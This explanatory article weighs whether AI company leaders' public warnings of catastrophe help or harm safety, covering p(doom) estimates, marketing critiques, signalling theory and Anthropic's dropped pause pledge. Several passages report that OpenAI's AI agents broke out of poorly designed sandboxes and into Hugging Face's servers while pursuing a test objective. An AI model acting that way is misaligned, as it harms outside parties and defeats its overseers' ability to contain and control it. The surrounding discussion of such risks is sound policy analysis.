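# Whether frank talk of catastrophic risk by AI company leaders helps or harms safety

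## The warnings and the dispute about them

Since 2023 the heads of several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have warned publicly that their technology could kill very many people, or everyone, while continuing to build it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI have all warned about advanced AI in open letters, interviews, US Senate testimony or long essays. Defenders of these warnings think they make a neglected danger respectable to discuss and bring regulation closer. Critics think they advertise the product, speed up the race to build AI, or help the companies write their own rules.

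Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond them. Neither term is precisely defined, and an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), called AGI "loosely defined".

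Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of a society, though legal definitions set lower thresholds. Extinction risk is the part of that risk in which all humans die. An engineered disease that killed a third of humanity would be a catastrophe but not an extinction. A speaker who gives one probability for "disaster" may mean either.

### The statement of May 2023

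On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..."

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, all heads of frontier AI companies, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Other signatories include Mustafa Suleyman, listed as chief executive of Inflection AI, Emad Mostaque, listed as chief executive of Stability AI, and two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign, and it did not name Musk among the signatories it highlighted. Two months earlier, Musk had signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, which drew few signatures from the leading laboratories.

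The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message" (*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). The statement's brevity let people who disagreed about the remedy sign together, but it also meant that signing committed nobody to any action, such as slowing down, publishing test results or accepting a particular law. On the same day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) questioned in a headline whether the whole thing was a marketing ploy.

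### What the percentages measure

Some leaders have gone further and given odds. The slang for these is p(doom), a speaker's own probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. Some speakers count only literal extinction as doom, while others, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained, include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Many also don't specify a time period. Because of these differences, two people who both say 20% can disagree completely about the risk.

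Musk has given the same probability range, 10 to 20%, for different events. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quoted him using it in Riyadh for AI that "goes bad" and, in conversation with Senator Ted Cruz, for humanity's annihilation by a deadline. He had earlier given the same range for AI ending humanity at the Abundance Summit, according to Windows Central. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reported that Cruz was still repeating the range in September 2026.

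Amodei's best-known estimate of catastrophic risk comes from a conference in Washington, where his interviewer asked for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then answered in his own words.

| Speaker | Date and occasion | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | October 2024, investment conference in Riyadh | 10–20% | AI "goes bad"; no period given |
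| Musk | 2025, interview with Cruz | 10–20% | Annihilation of humanity in five to ten years |
| Amodei | On record by June 2025 | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome, though some reports make it extinction |
| Amodei | 17 September 2025, Axios summit in Washington | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no period given |

The 25% is best read as an estimate of catastrophic risk. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) took it to cover existential disaster, severe misuse and threats to whole social systems. Amodei gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", which leaves nothing for a middling future, so he probably had not calculated the figure. Journalists have nonetheless tended to make the number sound more definite. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) presented his earlier range as the odds that AI "wipes away our species". Fifteen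 months later the same outlet described it as the chance of a catastrophic outcome.

Nobody has a method for calculating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, puts it at 10 to 20% and told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, puts it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Because the estimates vary so widely, a listener can learn from one how alarmed the speaker is, but not much about AI. Listeners may also misunderstand what the speaker means. In a laboratory, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put it, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside take it as they would an aircraft maker's statement that its next plane had a 10% chance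 of crashing.

Amodei himself raised a further difficulty in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed, and that good choices could make it very small. Musk made a similar point that September. According to Cumhuriyet (2026), he said the danger grows with each better model unless developers take more precautions. A single percentage therefore combines a guess about the technology with a guess about human conduct. Warnings are meant to change that conduct, and a warning that works lowers the probability of disaster. If no disaster occurs, its absence won't show whether the warning was false or effective.

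### From 2023 to November 2026

- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- October 2024: Musk gives 10 to 20% in Riyadh.
- 17 September 2025: Amodei gives 25% in Washington.
- 26 January 2026: Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a survey of the risks of powerful AI which, in the summary of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), warns of damage to civilisation unless people intervene quickly.
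- June 2026: Amodei publishes *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on the gap between the speed of AI and the speed of politics.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic sets off a public argument about extinction. His former colleague Evan Hubinger backs him and puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported.
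- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading, an event that Mowshowitz (2026) marked in *AI #195*, an issue of his newsletter.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes the second part of his essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publish OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

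By the last of these dates, the leaders were making specific requests, which the 2023 signatories had avoided. Amodei wants legislation that includes a brake on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with no human involved. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, though these could loosen over time. They write that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". Their essay is about control and, unlike the statement Altman signed in 2023, does not mention extinction. Both companies also reported sacrifices. Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September.

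### Sincerity, truth and effect

People who argue about these warnings often fail to separate three questions: whether the leaders believe the warnings, whether the warnings are true, and whether giving them does good.

The charge that these warnings are marketing is about whether the people making them are sincere. It came back in September 2026, when many readers took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or, in Axios's phrase, "fear marketing" ahead of a share sale. Memos, private conversations and costly decisions could help settle whether the warnings are sincere, but not whether the danger is real, which depends on how AI systems behave and what people do with them. Amodei complained to Axios in 2025 that everyone assumes the optimists and the pessimists are exaggerating, and no one asks what follows if they are right.

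Even a sincere and true warning can do harm. If a company head warns, honestly and correctly, that advanced AI could overpower a country's defences, an official who believes him may conclude that his own country must build it first. Vice President J.D. Vance came close to this reasoning in 2025, when an interviewer asked whether the government could step in to stop an AI that was out of control. He did not dispute the danger, but said he did not know, because if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

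Even a warning meant to raise a share price could frighten a legislature into passing a sound law. Proving that a leader spoke in good faith or hypocritically would therefore not show whether the warning helped or harmed safety.

The questions are partly related. Outsiders who cannot inspect the models may treat a leader's sincerity as evidence of whether the warnings are true, and faster regulation helps only if there is something dangerous to regulate.

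### The claimed benefits and harms

Defenders claim three benefits. The oldest is legitimacy, and Hendrycks makes that case most clearly. He described the 2023 statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry figures who had voiced their fears only in private, and he thought that even people in AI wrongly believed only a handful of people were worried. On this account, a signature from Altman or Hassabis matters mainly because it lets a junior engineer or a member of parliament raise the risk of extinction without looking like a crank. The second benefit is faster regulation, since legislators may act sooner on a danger that the manufacturer admits. The third is an informed public, and Amodei argues that when companies share detailed analyses of the risks, society oversees them better.

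Critics counter that such talk causes six harms. One is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, recently made this charge in response to Amodei's second essay. He objected that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he added that Amodei had nothing to say about keeping regulators in line. Le Pogam runs an AI business and has his own stake in the rules, but his objection would apply even if Amodei were sincere.

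Some critics call the warnings hype, because saying that a product might end the world also advertises how powerful it is. Others fear that talk of enormous power leads rival companies and states to race. Still others say that talk of extinction distracts from present problems, and in 2023 sceptics pointed to biased and incorrect answers from chatbots.

Fatigue is the risk that people stop listening or turn against the whole subject. Amodei partly accepts this concern. In his January essay he wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts, and that "a backlash was inevitable". He did not count company heads among those voices, but people tired of warnings may not make that distinction.

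The remaining harm is that a company known for candour about danger attracts people who care about danger, and some of them end up making its models more capable. Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic only months before he resigned. According to a reporter who interviewed him for a programme broadcast by TPT, Anthropic's reputation for safety drew him there. Amodei treats this pull as a benefit. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over, and he says that those companies then take more interest in it. This is a net gain only if imitation by other companies improves safety more than the extra talent harms it by speeding up development.

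The following sections group the evidence by type: the logic of warnings from interested parties, testimony from leaders and their critics, ethical and legal texts, experiments and polls, policy case studies, and data on money and careers. No single type settles the question. Logic can show when a warning from an interested party deserves belief, but not how listeners will respond to it. Most of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer. An experiment can isolate a message's effect on a few thousand respondents, but senators and investors may respond differently.

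Case studies and financial data cover the people who matter most, but the effect of the warnings is hard to separate from the effect of other events. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden about regulation before the 2023 statement appeared, and the Center cited a poll in its press release in which 61% of Americans already thought that AI threatened humanity's future. The warnings of September 2026 came weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. A legislator who became alarmed that month could have been reacting to Amodei's essay or to the break-in.

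## Whether a warning from an interested party is believable

When a company head says his product might kill everyone, his listeners know he has a stake in how they respond. Economists and lawyers have worked out fairly exact rules for when such a speaker should be believed. Most of these rules depend on what he loses by making the statement, and whether a liar would lose more.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

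Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without expense or penalty, whether or not it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a listener can learn something from cheap talk if both parties want roughly the same outcome, but learns less as their interests diverge.

In their best-known example, a speaker knows how large a risk is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The listener, who considers every value equally likely, must choose how strongly to respond, and the speaker always wants a response 0.1 stronger than the risk warrants. If the listener believed whatever number he heard, the speaker would add 0.1 to it. A listener who expects this subtracts 0.1, the speaker then adds more, and exact figures stop being informative. With this bias of 0.1, the speaker can credibly convey only whether the risk is above or below 0.3. With a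 bias of 0.25 or more, he can't credibly convey anything about its size.

On this analysis, a listener should take Amodei's 25% or Musk's 10 to 20% to mean "high" and ignore the exact number. The model also assumes that the listener knows which way the speaker is biased, and people disagree about which way AI leaders are. A founder raising money may want people to overrate AI's power, while one facing regulation may want them to underrate its dangers.

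A costly signal is an act or statement that would be too burdensome for someone who did not mean it. Michael Spence's example in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) was education. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can infer it from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able students find the degree easier to get. If it were equally hard for everyone, employers could learn nothing about ability from it. In the same way, Anthropic's delay in training its next model is evidence of sincerity only if a bluffing company would have refused to delay.

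US courts use a related idea, the statement against interest. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) admits some second-hand statements because they exposed the speaker to loss or liability, so a reasonable person would have made them only if he believed them. An AI leader's warning looks like such a statement, much as a carmaker would lose customers by saying that his cars might explode. The dispute over AI warnings is largely about whether AI leaders lose anything by giving them.

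### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a warning should change a listener's belief that a leader sincerely fears AI. Suppose the listener initially thinks the leader is as likely to be sincere as not. Suppose also that a sincere leader would warn the public with probability 0.6, since some sincere people keep quiet. How much the listener should revise that belief after a warning depends heavily on how often an insincere leader would give the same warning, which the listener has to estimate.

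Suppose a listener thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that a sincere leader would warn of catastrophe with probability 0.6. If warnings attract business, an insincere leader might give one with probability 0.5. Hearing a warning then raises the probability that the leader is sincere only from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.55. If warnings lose business, and an insincere leader would give one with probability only 0.1, the probability rises to about 0.86. These inputs are invented, but they show that a sceptic and a believer can agree about what a leader said and still disagree about whether the leader is sincere, because they disagree about whether warnings are good for business.

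A leader can sincerely believe in a danger and still be wrong, so proof of sincerity should raise a listener's estimate of the danger only modestly. Suppose the listener puts the chance that the danger is real at 20%, and that people who end up running AI companies would believe in it 80% of the time if it were real and 50% of the time if it were not, because the field attracted people who already feared it. Even if the listener became certain that a leader meant every word, his estimate should rise only to about 29%.

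Some evidence suggests the field did attract such people. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) described spending months in San Francisco, London and Oxford just over a decade earlier with people convinced that AI would probably wipe out humanity unless someone put safeguards in place. Many worked in AI, which was then "basically an abstract notion" with little presence in ordinary life. They had hardly anything to sell, so it is hard to call the fear a marketing invention. But they also formed their belief before there were any powerful systems to observe, so it is weak evidence about today's systems.

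### The argument that fear sells

Critics of the warnings are in effect arguing for the 0.5 in the example, or higher. Their most useful concept is criti-hype, which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech introduced in a 2021 essay and defined as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was complaining about critics who accept a company's boasts about its technology but call the result terrible instead of wonderful.

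Facebook is the clearest case of criticism that helps sell a product. After 2016, many critics claimed that targeted messages on the platform had swung the Brexit vote and an American election. According to Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, the journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that this alarm "supports Facebook's sales pitch", since advertisers want a platform that can change minds. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* attributes a similar point to the writer Cory Doctorow, about what Doctorow calls the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps promoting to investors. Vinsel appeared on a Vice podcast to apply the idea to AI. AI differs from Facebook's case in that the manufacturers supply much of the alarming criticism themselves.

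Warnings of catastrophe may help AI companies attract investment. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that because AI is enormously expensive to build and its business model is still speculative, investors need to believe that they are buying the most powerful technology in history. Serazio argues that saying AI could end the species makes it sound that powerful, and also implies that it can handle routine office work. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise argued that stories of rogue AI generate press and "impress potential investors", and considered the environmental damage done by the companies a greater threat.

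In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour observed that AI builders justify building AI by pointing to the risk that it might kill everybody. They argue that if conscientious people do not build it with proper constraints, worse people will build it without them. Such a warning promotes the speaker as well as the product, because it gives an investor or a government a reason to back this particular company, and to do it soon.

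The AI companies' conduct looks stranger beside that of older industries. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to call for more research, a tactic that other industries copied for decades. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts this with AI companies, which flood the public with warnings about possible future risks, and he sees these warnings as another way to protect a business. But the comparison could equally support the companies' defenders, because tobacco executives understood their commercial interest and denied the harm rather than warning of it.

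Readers also have a reason to distrust apparent confessions. In April 2026, The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* pointed to research going back to the 1940s, which has found that speakers can persuade people, especially educated or sceptical ones, by admitting the weaknesses of their own case. A seller who knows this has a motive to fake statements against interest. The column's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous for general release. OpenAI later released it, and according to the column, the main result of the episode was more curiosity about OpenAI.

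In May 2026 Yann LeCun told Axios, "Don't listen to CEOs", arguing that they have an interest in stressing the power of the products they sell. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *"Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja* relayed the interview, in which he also said people should ask economists about AI and jobs. But LeCun has an interest too. His company, AMI Labs, raised a billion dollars in March 2026 to develop an alternative to the large language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that investors leaving those models might move towards his research. Anyone who discounts Amodei's alarm because of his stake has the same reason to discount LeCun's reassurance.

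### What the heads of the richest companies said

If talk of extinction is good for business, the heads of the companies with the most AI business should talk about it often. The journalist Garrison Lovely tested this in late 2024 by collecting public statements by the heads of the largest technology companies. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, had grown in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years since ChatGPT appeared. Yet Musk was the only serving head of a Big Tech firm who had explicitly said that AI might end humanity, according to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*.

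| Executive | Company | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | "Not at all worried" about AGI arriving (2023) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid (2016); said that no system due within a year came near such a risk (2024) |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | Called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" (2018) |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Said that he had never worried about the technology (2023) |
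| Tim Cook | Apple | Called for regulation but did not answer a question about extinction (2023) |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | Named loss of human control as a possible downside (2023) |
| Elon Musk | Tesla and xAI | Has warned of extinction for over a decade |

One in nine is about 0.11. If these executives are a fair guide to how often commercial interest alone produces a warning, the worked example should use a figure near 0.1 for insincere leaders, and a warning should be given considerable weight.

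Executives at Microsoft and Meta may not be the right people to compare with those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Meta make their money from established businesses that alarm could damage, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors, whom they must convince of their future prospects. A reader of Lovely's article suggested that differences in market strategy might explain why executives talk so differently about the risk, and the comparison doesn't rule that out. The comparison does count against the cruder claim that the technology industry as a whole invented the danger to enrich itself.

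Lovely also followed individual leaders over time. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. Amodei published a long, hopeful essay a month later. Lovely argues that both men came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as their companies grew, which would have given them more reason to avoid frank talk. But a critic could say that the founders used fear while they needed money and engineers and dropped it once they had both. Neither account fits Amodei's later record neatly, since his gloomiest public statements came in 2025 and 2026, when Anthropic was far larger and preparing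 to sell shares.

Zuckerberg evidently thought that warnings about AI were bad for business. When he first met Musk in 2014, he wanted Musk to tone down his warnings, and he brought Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to help. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would get the impression that companies like his could do harm with AI.

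### Whether the pitch works as a pitch

Several writers have answered the marketing argument by questioning whether such warnings would attract buyers. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) describes a householder who calls the FBI when a door-to-door salesman offers a microwave that cooks perfectly but paralyses its owner and has a 2 to 25% chance of killing the human race. The 2% is a figure Altman once gave for extinction, and the 25% is the figure Amodei gives for disaster.

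After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, argued that if the warnings from Anthropic's researchers were marketing, they were "a massive failure". Politicians had used the warnings to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres. A pause would badly hurt the companies, which needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and were preparing to sell shares. Kantrowitz was talking about employees, however, and a chief executive chooses his words and timing with more care for the company than a researcher who has just resigned. Kantrowitz also noted that researchers can make money from speaking out, through podcasts, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, though he did not think this made the warnings false.

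Even a leader who directly asks for a slowdown may be risking little. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, treated press reports that Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development as "a lot of free marketing" ahead of the share sales. His reading is plausible where nobody expects a pause to happen. The less likely governments are to halt the whole industry, the less revenue a leader risks by asking them to, and the request still brings publicity. A company that pauses its own development, by contrast, takes a loss whatever anyone else does.

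LeCun has argued both sides of this question. He said that chief executives gain by stressing their products' power, but five months later he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that "AI can kill us all" was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He also called Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei is wrong but sincere. The first two remarks are compatible if claims of power appeal to investors and corporate customers while talk of extinction frightens voters. That is probably close to the truth, so a warning may attract capital and hostile legislation at the same time.

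### What motives reveal about the danger

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone and want governments to stop the race towards it, think most of this debate is beside the point. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that knowing about a profit motive helps "a little" in judging how far to trust a chief executive, but not in predicting how a machine smarter than people would behave.

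They add that people with no company to promote gave the warning first. They say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and that they advised Amodei against his push to scale up AI systems. Concern is also now widespread outside the companies. In a 2023 survey of roughly 800 published AI researchers, which Smith reproduces, about a third put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more.

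Their logic is sound, but it applies only to arguments that outsiders can check for themselves. Amodei has published his reasons for expecting AI to acquire dangerous goals, so anyone can criticise them. But when a company describes what an unreleased model can do, outsiders often have only its word, so the speaker's motives matter a great deal.

Some critics do address the danger itself. Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does, and that the doom scenario depends on mistaking a regular pattern in the model's output for an inner cause that could generate new aims. This is a real objection, and its merit doesn't depend on the executives' motives. But it is less reassuring than Seymour supposes, because in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a test objective, and they did so whether or not they had goals in his sense.

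### Sincere warnings that sell

There is little evidence that company leaders invented a danger they don't believe in. Altman wrote about his fear before he had a company to promote. An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely that they had discussed the subject with nearly everyone relevant "in very private settings" and that the concern was usually genuine. Several of the harshest critics agree. Seymour does not doubt that people like Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. In Prospect, Philip Ball argued that Silicon Valley has cultivated the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it. If he is right, the marketing helped create the sincere belief, and a private memo full of dread would be weaker evidence than it appears.

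A better version of the marketing argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. Serazio writes that a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, "intentional or not". In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus applies the point to campaigners outside the companies, who had nothing to sell and wanted to slow AI down. He argues that by insisting world-changing AI was imminent, they gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. If he is right, a chief executive who is sincerely worried about AI could also promote it by accident.

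These critics mostly infer how much the warnings help the companies sell their products. Jacobin notes that talk of extinction "hasn't hurt business", but the models also became much more useful over the same years, which alone could explain the companies' commercial success.

Until someone measures the effect, a listener can at least separate the parts of a warning that flatter the company from the parts that embarrass it. The Hugging Face break-in had both. It advertised the AI agents' abilities by showing that they could plan and carry out such an attack. But LeCun blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents. A company that admits to such a fault is telling investors and regulators that it could not control its own test, which is much more damaging than saying that AI is powerful.

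## Warning about a technology while building it

Heads of AI companies keep building the technology they warn about, and many listeners think this is reason enough to dismiss the warning. These critics argue that someone who believes a product may kill everyone should not build it. They may mean that the leader is contradicting himself, that he is a hypocrite, or that he does not believe what he says. One of these accusations can be true of a leader even if another is false.

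### Contradiction, hypocrisy and disbelief

A person can say "AI may kill everyone" and "I am building AI" without contradiction. The two statements conflict only if one adds a principle, such as that nobody should build something that might kill everyone, whatever other people do. Company heads reject that principle because they think a dangerous technology may be less dangerous in their hands than in someone else's, though this may be bad reasoning.

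Hypocrisy concerns conduct, so a chief executive with consistent beliefs is still a hypocrite if he tells the industry to slow down but exempts his own company. Comparing what he asked of others with what he did can settle the accusation.

Building AI doesn't by itself show that a chief executive disbelieves his own warnings about it. Those who accuse him of disbelief argue that a man who thought his factory would kill his family would close it. But everyone who runs an AI company builds AI, whether they are frightened or cynical, and people who kept away from the technology out of fear don't run AI companies.

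Altman's warnings from before OpenAI existed suggest that the fear is real, as does the concern of researchers outside the companies. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more. None of this shows how much the fear influences any particular leader's decisions, and a sincere belief can have very little effect on what a person does.

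### The builders' defence

The builders reply that others will build AI anyway, that a careful company at the front can set norms and inform law, and that stopping alone would change little. Amodei made the case for the careful company in 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, after his interviewer said that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He replied that Anthropic had held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure how safe the model was and unsure that it wanted to "kick off a race". He thought Anthropic had lost real business because of the delay.

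His other example was the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules that tie stricter safeguards to more capable models. The evidence supports him on this example. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023. It adds that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. It is harder to establish whether the copied frameworks have made any model safer.

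The claim that others will build AI anyway rests mostly on competition with China. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis discussed slowing down and named "geopolitical adversaries" as the reason they could not, according to the Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*. Even people who want a halt agree that one country would gain little by stopping alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause.

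The institute draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the leaders as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each would lose by stopping unless the others stopped too. It therefore proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop everyone. The coalition would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. On this view, a leader who can't safely stop alone should campaign for an agreement that lets everyone stop together.

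Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei's January essay essentially affirmed his commitment to racing by "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless". The complaint has some force, because a prominent leader who calls a halt impossible makes it a little harder to achieve. The argument that others will go ahead is also a weaker defence for a leading company than for one trying to catch up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress and that others would struggle to reach them. If so, others might still build the same systems without Anthropic, but probably later.

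### Testing the defence with numbers

Suppose that without the careful company, the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If the company exists, it leads the field 30% of the time, and when it leads the risk is only 10%. Some other company leads the remaining 70% of the time. Call the risk in those cases r. The total risk is then

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × r.

If the careful company had no effect on its rivals, r would stay at 20% and the total would fall to 17%. But a strong new competitor may make its rivals hurry. If r rises to 22%, the total is 18.4%, and the company has still made the world safer. If r rises to 25%, the total is 20.5%, and the world would have been safer without the company. The break-even value of r is about 24.3%.

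These figures are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. Defenders think rivals copy the careful company's safeguards, which could push r below 20%. Critics think the company's products, discoveries and fundraising speed up its rivals and push r higher. Even someone who accepts the other figures needs to know r to settle the question, and nobody has measured it. A model of the race can suggest whether r rises or falls, but not how much it has changed in this industry.

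The company also has less room for error if it overrates its own safety or its chance of leading. If the risk when it leads is really 15%, the break-even value of r falls from 24.3% to about 22.1%. If that risk is 10% but the company leads only a tenth of the time, the break-even value is about 21.1%, so even a careful company can do net harm by making its rivals slightly more reckless.

This calculation compares a world that has the company with one in which nobody founded it. A chief executive deciding today whether to close the company faces a different choice. His rivals have already learned from his models, and many of his staff would probably go to work for them, so closing the company could be wrong even if founding it was too.

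### The pause pledge

Anthropic's best answer to the charge used to be a promise to pause under certain conditions. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed levels of capability and the safeguards each required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities outpace safeguards.

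The pledge always had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

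On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular public Risk Reports and a list of safety goals that it called nonbinding. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. The policy likewise argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July text, concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

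Another reason Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and noted that no company could meet the strictest security standard by itself.

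Another argument against self-imposed promises in general is that they give a company a reason to delay admitting a danger. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. But he accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter on his post recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to the mast. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei had praised the company's history of "sticking to our commitments".

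Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought breaking the commitment openly was more honest than breaking it silently later. Williams and Freund came round to a similar view, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also pointed out that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway will not have that effect.

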